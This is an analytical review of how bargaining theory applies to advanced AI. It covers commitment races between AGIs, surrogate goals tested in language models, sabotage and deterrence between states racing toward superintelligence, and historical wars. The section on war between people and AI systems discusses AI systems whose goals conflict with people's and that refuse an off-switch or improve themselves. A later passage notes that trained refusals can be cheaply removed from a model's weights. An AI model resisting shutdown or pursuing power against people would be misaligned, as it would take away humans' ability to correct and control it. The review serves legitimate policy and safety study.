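His argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, even if the rival made the threat only because it expected the agent to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore influence what later agents choose. The order depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time, because an agent cannot give in to a commitment it has not yet discovered or worked out. All the agents would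 benefit if they learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing early.

Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and go to war because each sees the other's demand as bullying.

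The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend 50–50 in the 100-point dispute, but they differ if a treaty with a third country prevents A from accepting more than 50 in any settlement. A can then gain at most 20 over war, while B can still gain 40. The Nash solution is still 50–50, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of its largest possible gain, leaving A with about 43 and B with about 57. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 107, and they fight although each is asking only for what it considers fair.

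One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, that others would more easily believe the commitment, and that reputation might restrain an AGI less. He says he holds his claims weakly. His argument shows that agents have a motive to commit early, but not that this motive outweighs the motive to learn more. Which is stronger depends partly on whether others can verify the commitment. Schelling noted that a commitment the other side can't see is a needless loss of flexibility, so an agent has little reason to hurry until it can prove that it is bound.

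### Bargaining before the bargaining begins

An agent can commit to a way of bargaining rather than to one rigid demand. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who each eventually commit to a program. The program sets what its agent will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails, and it can take the other agent's program into account. The pre-bargaining phase ends at time T, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. The programs then bargain, and if they lock in incompatible demands, each carries out its plan for that case, which may be war.

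Before T, an agent can make partial commitments and leave the details until it knows more. For example, it might commit never to accept less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. This relieves some of the pressure to rush, but partial commitments can still clash. If one side commits never to accept less than 50 percent and the other never to accept less than 51, no division satisfies both.

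An agent can also spend the time thinking or improving its ability to commit, and it can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated conditional program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might lock in a high demand, expecting her to give in when she sees it. She can visibly close her channel to show him that his commitment would not influence her. This is Schelling's advantage of being out of reach, and it carries the same danger, because Bob may close his channel too, and both may then commit without seeing what the other has done.

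Unlike most formal work on commitment, DiGiovanni's model does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, in which each correctly predicts the other's behavior. The two sides in the 100-point dispute can therefore misjudge each other. Suppose each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other will bind itself to 60. Binding itself is then worth 51 points on average, and staying flexible is worth 47. Both sides bind themselves, so war is certain, although each thought it had a 30 percent chance. Better inference would help if the sides had evidence about each other's habits, but two agents that have never met may have very little.

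The model leaves out private information, commitments that are only partly credible, disputes among more than two agents, and the choices of the AI systems' developers. It is also qualitative, so it gives no estimate of how often such bargaining would fail.

### Refusing to give in

Some decision theorists reply that a rational agent would not let a rival profit from committing first. In the 100-point dispute, suppose B adopts a policy for when A has bound itself to demanding 60: B fights 40 percent of the time and gives in the other 60 percent. A then averages 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 from binding itself, less than the 50 it would get from an even split. Any chance of fighting above one in three is enough to make binding itself the worse choice for A. If A understands the policy, it stays flexible and B never has to fight.

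B can make this a conditional commitment, or it can use an updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have been best before it learned what its rival had done. An updateless B does not give in merely because A moved first. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't apply to such an agent once it exists, because he defines his agents as ignoring how their situation arose.

B's policy may come too late to deter A. If A bound itself before learning of the policy, B must either fight 40 percent of the time or abandon the policy. The policy also depends on a view of what is fair, and A may sincerely believe that it deserves 60. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have the same incentive to do it too early. DiGiovanni likewise treats a decision to follow an updateless theory as a commitment, and he doesn't assume that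 agents will converge on any one theory.

### Making a clash less destructive

A more modest approach leaves the demands alone and reduces the damage when they conflict. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

A treaty to split the prize evenly does not qualify. A side that expects to bind itself and have its rival give way expects to get 60, so it would lose by signing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that both sides may believe this at once, and that each has a reason to claim to believe it even if it doesn't.

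In the 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni suggests that agents could bargain as before but honour the result of a simulated war if their demands clash. In the 100-point dispute, an accurate simulation would give each side an even chance of the prize without the damage of a real war, so a clash would be worth 50 points to each instead of 30. But this would also remove the reason for restraint, because each side would get 10 points more by committing to demand 60 than by staying flexible, whatever the other did.

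DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to join such a scheme only if their rivals' demands don't rise as a result. Under one version of this condition, which he calls participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its rival had stayed out. If both sides still bind themselves half the time, simulated war raises each side's average from 45 to 50.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve the problem of restraint differently, by replacing the real contest with a token game that has exactly the same incentives. In the 100-point dispute, each side would write "bind" or "flexible" on a piece of paper, and the two would reveal their papers together. If both wrote "bind", they would split the prize evenly, and each would then pay 20 points to an outsider who had bought the right to that payment beforehand. Each would be left with 30, just as if they had fought. Every other outcome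 would be the same as in the table.

The outsider's claim is worth 40 points if both sides bind themselves and nothing otherwise. An outsider who puts the chance of that at one in four would pay up to 10 points. Splitting 10 points equally gives each side 5 whatever happens, which raises each side's average from 45 to 50. The price must stay hidden until they have played, so that it doesn't change their beliefs about each other, and they must make no other commitments before the sale. They must also be able to enforce the payments, which would be hard for hostile governments.

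### Surrogate goals

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement redirects a threat towards something harmless. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the market. Bob could give his agent an additional goal, called a surrogate goal, of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and make the agent weigh this as heavily as preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

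In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Simply instructing the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked best. A three-step procedure did nearly as well. In it, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original.

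The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tested only the target of the threat. Each threat also had an obvious harmless counterpart, which real threats may lack. For a surrogate goal to work, Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burning money. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent gives in to it slightly more readily than to the harmful one.

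### Whether agents would agree to these schemes in time

Each agent must want to take part in such a scheme, not just benefit if everyone does. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that make their usual demands and then renegotiate if the demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program and gets at least as much as it would by conceding fully to the other's demand. Two sides that both demanded 60 would therefore get at least 40 each, instead of the 30 each would get from war.

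The three researchers prove that this bound can't be improved in general. How much it guarantees depends on the demands. If both sides demand 70, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 result, a side that concedes gets only 30, so the guarantee is no better than war.

The fallback also has to depend on what B would have demanded if A had refused to renegotiate. If A offered 40 to every rival whose demand clashed with its own, B would risk nothing by binding itself. It would get 40 if A was bound, the same as by giving way, and 60 instead of 50 if A was flexible. But what B would have demanded is harder to verify than what it is demanding now. DiGiovanni's agenda includes the question of whether surrogate goals could avoid this difficulty, since a rival might only have to check that the agent has the goal and makes its own decisions.

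The agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player, and found that token games with payments between the players offered safe improvements far more often than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other.

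DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but he worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. Developers might, for example, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. That seems a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis if it couldn't reach a human to approve it. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If an agent sets its demands first and only then makes threats against it harmless, its rivals have reason to suspect that it demanded more because it knew the threats wouldn't hurt it.

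## States competing for advanced AI: the bargaining model applied

The agents in the last two sections can inspect each other and make binding commitments, but their odds of winning a war stay the same. Advanced AI could change those odds too. A state with much more capable AI than its rivals might use it to design new weapons, break into their computer systems or outgrow them. In the extreme case, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no one else could constrain it.

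### A promise the winner could break

Suppose A is about to gain such a lead and offers B a treaty that guarantees B's independence and a share of the new wealth. B would much rather have this than a war. But states usually keep treaties because other states may retaliate against a state that breaks one, stop trading with it or refuse future agreements. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from any of this. B knows that before it signs, so it has a reason to attack while it still can.

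This is preventive war in an extreme form. In the earlier example, with a prize worth 10, no bargaining procedure could prevent war if A's chance of winning would rise above about 0.978. The threshold was that high because a later war would still have cost A 2, leaving it an expected gain of about 7.8 at the threshold. If AI made victory both certain and costless, A could secure all 10, well above 7.8.

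The argument concerns promises about how A will use its lead. A promise not to acquire the lead is easier to enforce, because A would have to break it while B could still respond. But B must be able to detect the breach in time and have a response that would hurt B less than war.

### Sabotage instead of war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states already have such a response, because they can sabotage each other's AI projects. The paper is concerned with projects that aim at superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state might build it by letting AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. The first state to succeed might then build a missile defence that stops any retaliation, or find every submarine its rivals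 have hidden. If it lost control of its AI instead, its rivals would still be in danger, so they have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for the preventive motive. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both rivals built their arsenals, so these examples show that the motive can arise but not that it usually leads to an attack.

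Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary halt to AI development. Armed forces want the capabilities that a halt would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect states to rely instead on a series of increasingly hostile acts. Spying comes first, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or with a model's weights (the learned values that determine its behaviour). Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the data centre, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They consider it the default because attacking is easy and defending is hard. Putting a data centre deep underground, for instance, could make construction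 take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage the work in the meantime.

Sabotage helps in the bargaining model if it stops the shift in power with smaller losses than war. In the preventive-war example, B gets 3 by attacking and at most 1 by waiting while A becomes unbeatable. If B could instead wreck A's project, losing only 0.5 in the process, and go on sharing the prize equally, it would get 4.5. A would foresee this and might not start the project at all. This works only if B recognises the danger in time, the sabotage succeeds, and A doesn't respond by going to war.

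### Doubts that the lead would be decisive

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views about where the danger lies. In it, Fearon doubts that AI would free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. He argues that AI could not reliably destroy all of a well-prepared rival's weapons in one strike, or provide a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its control systems off any network. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

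If Fearon is right, the lead changes the odds of winning, but war remains destructive. Suppose A would be certain to win a later war but would lose 5 of the 10 points to retaliation. A would then get only 5 by fighting, well below the 7.8 at which war becomes unavoidable, so an agreement is possible again under some bargaining rules.

Mueller replies in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Brundage warns that a government which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Better inference could prevent such a war if the evidence available beforehand was good enough to show that the fear was mistaken. The evidence may not be good enough, since nobody has seen the technology used this way.

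The fear also has to be fairly strong before attacking makes sense. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states' independence. Suppose that, compared with continued peace, a preventive war would leave B 30 points worse off and domination by A would leave it 100 points worse off. B then attacks only if it thinks domination is more than 30 percent likely. If B considers each of these three things 70 percent likely, given the ones before, it puts the chance of domination at about 34 percent and attacks, but at 60 percent each the chance is about 22 percent and it doesn't.

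Estimates of the risk differ widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two others at the low end (*Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*). *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, identifies the variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack.

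One such variable is how much B would lose by fighting now. If A already has nuclear weapons, B might lose 80 points in a preventive war instead of 30, and it would have to be 80 percent sure of being dominated before it attacked. This is a good reason to expect few preventive wars between nuclear powers, but a weaker reason to expect no sabotage. If a cyberattack was sure to work and B would lose only 5 points by launching it, B would gain by doing so whenever the risk of domination was above 5 percent.

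### Doubts that sabotage would deter

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through attacks. Given both, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The probability that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show how an argument can probably fail even when each of its steps is fairly likely.

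Delaney sees several ways for deterrence to break down. An AI project doesn't become intolerable at any definite moment, so the leader could enlarge its training runs little by little and never give its rival a clear reason to act. The leader might also announce severe retaliation for any attack on its data centres. If its rival had already promised to attack them, both could be bound to carry out their threats, like the two sides in the last section that both demanded 60. Delaney also lists replies: a vague threat can still deter, and a saboteur who starts with small attacks shows where its limits are while there is still time to negotiate.

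Better defences could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains the objection that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. For the same reason, Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see the companies' work and disrupt it without bombing. A company that wants to protect its secrets is unlikely to want this.

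Other proposals aim to make a rival's lead less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States invest in resilience and in ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. If this worked, a rival's progress would shift the odds in a war less, so there would be less to gain from stopping it.

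### Signals that a leader would not abuse its lead

A could also try to show B that it would use its lead harmlessly. Patell and Guest adapt signalling models by Fearon to test when B should believe this. In their games, A is approaching a decisive advantage and is either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B can only estimate how likely each is. A sends a costly signal, and B sees it and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't attack, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to dominate B. If A is restrained, it gains nothing from dominating B.

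Suppose each side would lose 30 in a preventive war, and that if A dominated B, an aggressive A would gain 80 and B would lose 100. The kinds of signal differ in when A takes a loss.

| Signal | When A pays | Can it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it dominates B | Yes, if the penalty is at least 80 |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent now | Now, whatever it does later | No |
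| Installment cost, such as upkeep on a base | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund if it holds back | Yes, if the deposit is at least 80 |

Sinking costs would not convince B that A is restrained. A costly signal usually convinces because a bluffer would not want to copy it, but here an aggressive A has more reason to send the signal than a restrained one. A restrained A would spend at most 30 to avoid a war that costs 30, while an aggressive A would spend up to 110, because it would avoid the war and gain 80 later. An aggressive A would therefore accept any expense that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from it.

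Tied hands and deposits make domination unprofitable, so even an aggressive A holds back, and B doesn't learn A's character from these signals either. Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive A would rather fight now than hold an advantage it couldn't use, perhaps because it expects B to catch up. If the penalty is large enough, only a restrained A sends the signal, so B learns which type of A it faces and goes to war with the aggressive one.

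Few penalties would still matter to a state with a decisive advantage. Voters may not punish their government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the voters benefit, and foreign governments may no longer be able to. A deposit that the state loses if it breaks its promise avoids relying on either. Patell and Guest imagine the United States keeping a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a deposit that is huge today may look trivial after AI has multiplied the economy, and a state able to dominate its rivals might also be able to take its deposit back by force.

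A's character may also change, since governments are replaced and power may change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest show that even if B is sure A is restrained today, B attacks if the chance of A turning aggressive exceeds B's cost of war divided by its loss from domination, which is 30 percent here. This risk matters most when B relies on A's good character. A penalty of 80 would still stop an A that turned aggressive later, unless its new leaders valued domination at more than 80.

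The remaining possibility is for the United States to make domination impossible by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to help anyone subjugate another country. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It would reassure B completely, but they doubt that anyone could provide one at present. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and ordinary scientific work by a harmless system could still lead to weapons. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, which would make it hard for people to correct the system if its goals turned out to be wrong.

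More modest measures may be enough if B is unsure what it is facing. In the three-step example, B attacked when it considered each step 70 percent likely. If American assurances lowered only its estimate of the last step, from 70 to 60 percent, the risk of domination would fall to about 29 percent, and B would stay at peace. If B expects to catch up eventually, the assurances only have to hold until then. Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures, such as diplomacy, a stronger role for Congress in decisions on war, and written rules that tell AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They warn that some of these could have the opposite effect. For example, a new policy on AI-derived weapons might persuade rivals that such weapons were about to appear.

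### What rivals can see and what they can't

B's estimates depend on what it can observe. A large data centre is hard to hide because it draws a great deal of power. Overhead images don't show the algorithms running inside, or models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. A better algorithm can change what a data centre produces without changing how it looks.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways to check on AI development. Some come from controls on nuclear material, and others use features that manufacturers could add to AI chips.

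| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | What they compute |
| Chips that time signals from known landmarks | A chip's position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres | What the chip is doing |
| Chips that need regular authorisation to keep running | Whether anyone has tampered with a chip or moved it without permission | Activity on chips without this feature |
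| Tamper-evident cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Undeclared chips |
| AI inspectors that report only a verdict | Whether a project keeps to agreed limits | Whether both sides can trust the inspector |

They call AI inspectors speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI could read a rival's code on site and report only whether the project had broken the rules. This resembles the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed for software agents, and it would be just as hard to protect from tampering.

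Verifying restraint is harder than counting chips. Patell and Guest say that B would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't be used against it and that no others exist. Ruling out hidden systems might mean tracking most of the large-scale computing in the United States. Inspecting a known system once isn't enough either, because anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals afterwards.

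In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Vaynman and Volpe explain why ordinary arms control fits AI badly. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and fairly few uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same. Inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets in the process of telling them apart. The strong B had the same problem when it kept inspectors out because they would also have found its weak point. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Inspectors would then have less to look at, provided that nobody ran military systems on civilian machines.

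More openness may not always reduce the risk of war. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how far anyone has got, so a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow, secretive one. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Openness can also strengthen the preventive motive, which complicates Kreps's view. B relaxes if it learns that A is further behind than it feared, but it may decide to attack if it learns that A is nearly there. Openness is safest when the two sides can also agree to slow down and check that they have done so.

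### War between people and AI systems

AI systems could also be a party to a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. These systems wouldn't need their own government, since they could fight a civil war inside an existing state.

The information failures that Goldstein expects have several sources, and only some are mistakes in reasoning. Many people doubt that AI systems could be more than obedient tools, so human leaders might take victory for granted and never consider bargaining. Better reasoning would correct that. Other difficulties come from missing knowledge. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test scores into a chance of winning a war. The systems can also behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to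 learn from.

Ignorance doesn't cause war by itself, because two sides that know equally little can arrive at the same estimate. Goldstein anticipates this objection and replies that people and AI systems may analyse evidence so differently that their estimates diverge. Better inference would bring the estimates closer if one side's analysis is faulty, but it may not if the two sides start from different prior beliefs. And an AI system that did know its own strength would still have the usual reasons to exaggerate or hide it, however well both sides reasoned.

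The commitment problem follows much more clearly from the situation. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. People who made a bargain with them today would expect them to demand better terms later. Goldstein thinks some of the main disputes might also be over power itself. If AI systems accept an off-switch, or people accept the systems' right to improve themselves, the side that gives way is weaker in every later dispute, like the state that was asked to give up land across the river.

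This problem is more serious when power shifts suddenly. Goldstein cites Fearon's result that rational actors can often bargain their way through gradual change, and argues that AI is more dangerous because its abilities sometimes appear suddenly. The evidence is that language models' scores on certain tests jumped once the models had enough training. But by Goldstein's own account nobody can convert test scores into odds of victory, so a jump in scores may not mean a jump in military power. A cap on AI capabilities, which Goldstein recommends, would address the problem directly. Like a treaty against building superintelligence, it would have to come while the side that feared the shift could still enforce it.

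Goldstein adds a problem that affects how far a war would escalate. In an example with made-up payoffs, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to show it too. Human enemies have often settled on limits that both could recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. AI systems may have no cities, territory or civilians that an enemy could spare in return.

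Capable negotiators could overcome some of this. Neither side gains by breaking a limit that the other keeps, so each has reason to believe the other's proposal of one. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing price lists for acts of war, which here might match each human city to a particular cluster of computers. Most of Goldstein's other proposals would instead change the situation, such as by giving AI systems a territory of their own, a place in democratic institutions, or property rights that let them gain from trade.

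All of this assumes that the two sides are roughly matched. Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are dramatically stronger than people, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap grows. A system with that kind of lead would lose almost nothing, and people could not make it keep any earlier agreement.

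## Past wars and laboratory bargaining: evidence from human decision-makers

No state has gone to war over advanced AI, so the evidence about which causes of war operate comes from people. Historians have reconstructed what leaders knew before particular wars, political scientists have compared pairs of countries over decades, and experimenters have paid students to bargain under the threat of a costly lottery. Hardly any of these people could prove to a rival what they privately knew or bind themselves to a settlement. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of what improved inference and intelligence can do than of what verifiable disclosure or credible commitment could do.

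### Secrets and bluster in 1904 and 1914

In 1904 Japan went to war with Russia over Korea and Manchuria. Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. As Fearon points out, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 1. In the 100-point dispute, estimates of 0.95 and 0.5 would leave no division that satisfied both sides.

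Japan's estimate rested on better information. Its intelligence service had given the army a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that had seen little fighting. Other governments could learn some of this, since the British, recently allied with Japan, understood the Japanese army's quality much better than other Europeans did.

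The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war with Japan, which they thought would drain resources from more important places. But they believed that Japan would not dare attack and would have to settle for less, so they made no real concessions in the proposals the two governments exchanged during 1903. Almost all historians who have examined the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had.

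Russia's underestimate of Japan's army stood in the way of peace, and Japan had no good way to correct it. Russia had little reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and publishing a war plan would have helped Russia prepare. Japan's more accurate view of its own strength may even have made a settlement harder. If its leaders had underestimated their army as Europeans generally did, they might have accepted Russia's terms.

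Ten years later, German leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state, Jagow, had already discounted such warnings, writing to his ambassador in London three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the same ambassador began to report that Britain might join France and Russia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that Britain and France might mistake German mobilisation for a bluff and promise Russia their support as a bluff in return.

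Bethmann also hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria. Revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he might have lost the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned the British public against him. He therefore avoided asking London directly what it would do in a war, and pretended to go along with a conference proposed by Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary. Fearon thinks this may be why Grey did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

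Better inference would have helped little here. The Germans were right that Russia would have issued the same warning if it had been bluffing, and a cleverer reader of the telegrams would still have had only words as evidence. Verifiable disclosure might have helped, though it is hard to say how a government could prove to an inspector that it is willing to fight. Fearon suggests that leaders' belief in the advantage of attacking first also left so little room for a settlement that a few costly signals committed both sides to war.

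Cases like these can show that a mechanism was part of leaders' reasoning, but not how often it causes wars, and they depend on contested history. Fearon notes that an important school of historians believes Germany's leaders wanted the war of 1914. One war can also fit two explanations. Fearon uses the dispute over Finland's islands as an example of a commitment problem, and elsewhere in the same article he uses the same war as an example of private information, in which a small state fights a losing war to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

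### What Britain learned before 1939

In Powell's reading, Britain fought in 1939 because it had come to understand Hitler, the opposite of the 1904 case. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the most senior official in the British Foreign Office, wrote that this might be only the first step in Germany's expansion eastwards, but that "we should not rush to conclusions". Britain and France then made larger and larger concessions.

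Powell describes these offers as screening, the sensible policy for a bargainer who doesn't know how much the other side wants. Each offer is meant to satisfy a rival with modest aims, so a refusal or a fresh demand shows that the rival's aims are larger. By the time Hitler had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, screening had shown that his aims were larger, and this was a reason to fight.

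Powell also considers whether the uncertainty that mattered was Hitler's. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had reason to doubt that it would stand firm over Poland. Powell grants that this account fits the events of the summer and autumn of 1939 quite well, including the months of "Phony War" that followed the declarations of war. He rejects it as the full explanation because Germany attacked Britain in 1940.

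On Powell's account, a British government with better intelligence would have stopped making concessions sooner. That might have deterred Hitler while Germany was weaker, or it might only have made the war start earlier.

### How long wars last

If secrets were the main cause of war, fighting should reveal them, and most wars should be fairly short. Wars between states often are. Powell cites a count of 78 such wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about fifteen months on average. Thirteen of them lasted at least three years, including six that lasted at least five.

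By contrast, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. These figures come from Fearon's study of civil wars, on which he bases his doubt that the two sides can keep secrets from each other through years of fighting. If he is right, a commitment problem could explain why both sides fight on. Rebels who disarm as part of a settlement become weaker, and a government that has promised them a share of power may then have little reason to keep its word.

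However, the durations are weaker evidence than they look. A short war between states need not have been about secrets, because one side's victory can end a commitment problem by force. And a war can be long without a commitment problem, since in Baliga and Sjöström's model a strong side has to fight for a long time to prove its strength. Fearon's claim that fighters come to know each other is also his judgement about many wars, and nobody measured the beliefs of the people who fought them.

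If he is right, ordinary commanders learn most of what they need within a few years. Actors with better inference might learn it in weeks and avoid the early part of such a war. Better inference would not help in later years, when both sides already understand the situation but still can't rely on a settlement.

### Iraq in 2003

Governments kept real secrets from each other in 1904 and 1914, but the American and Iraqi governments may have deceived themselves before the American invasion of Iraq. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, tested the rationalist account against the Iraq war and found it inadequate. He concluded that private information was not an important obstacle to a bargain. Instead, the two governments caused their own failures of information by forming "self-deluding beliefs and expectations". He added that bargaining theory ignores the cost of governing a defeated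 country and the influence of domestic interest groups, both of which contributed to this war. He called for a behavioural theory of war that starts from how people actually form beliefs.

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro replied that they could explain the invasion strictly within the rationalist framework. Lake summarised their model's main innovation in a response on The Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. A state that invests in weapons becomes stronger only after a delay, which gives a rival time to attack first, but the rival may not know whether the state is investing.

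A war like this could be rational and still rest on a mistake. Suppose, as in the calculation about AI and domination, that the United States would lose 30 points by invading and 100 if Iraq secretly completed a nuclear weapon. It would then invade if it put the chance of a weapon above 30 percent. If it invaded at an estimate of 40 percent, and such estimates were accurate on average, six in ten of these wars would be fought against a state that was not going to complete a weapon. The invaders' failure to find nuclear weapons therefore doesn't prove that they had reasoned badly.

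It doesn't show that they had reasoned well either. Lake answered that someone can always construct a rational model that predicts preventive war, but that doesn't make it the right model for the case. A critic in the Washington Monthly asked how a strike on a few nuclear facilities could have been too costly for the United States when invading the country and occupying it for nearly a decade was not. The critic added that the occupation was planned from the beginning, so it can't be explained as a miscalculation.

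Weapons inspections might have averted war. According to another contributor to The Duck of Minerva, inspectors usually cover the places where building weapons would be cheapest. Building them elsewhere costs more, so a state's promise not to build is easier to believe, and a smaller bribe is enough to make it keep that promise. But Saddam Hussein did what he could to confuse the inspectors before February 2003. He had some reason to think this was safe, because he had repeatedly broken the terms that ended the 1991 war and the United States had responded only with occasional air strikes.

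The two accounts imply different predictions about more capable governments. If Lake is right, better inference could have prevented the invasion, because each side would have noticed that its beliefs did not follow from the evidence. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the reasoning was adequate but the information was poor, and the remedy would have been better intelligence or inspections that Iraq had a reason to accept. Neither remedy would do much about interest groups that wanted the war. To choose between the accounts, historians would have to establish how officials made their estimates, and in particular whether a report that Iraq had no weapons programme would have changed those estimates.

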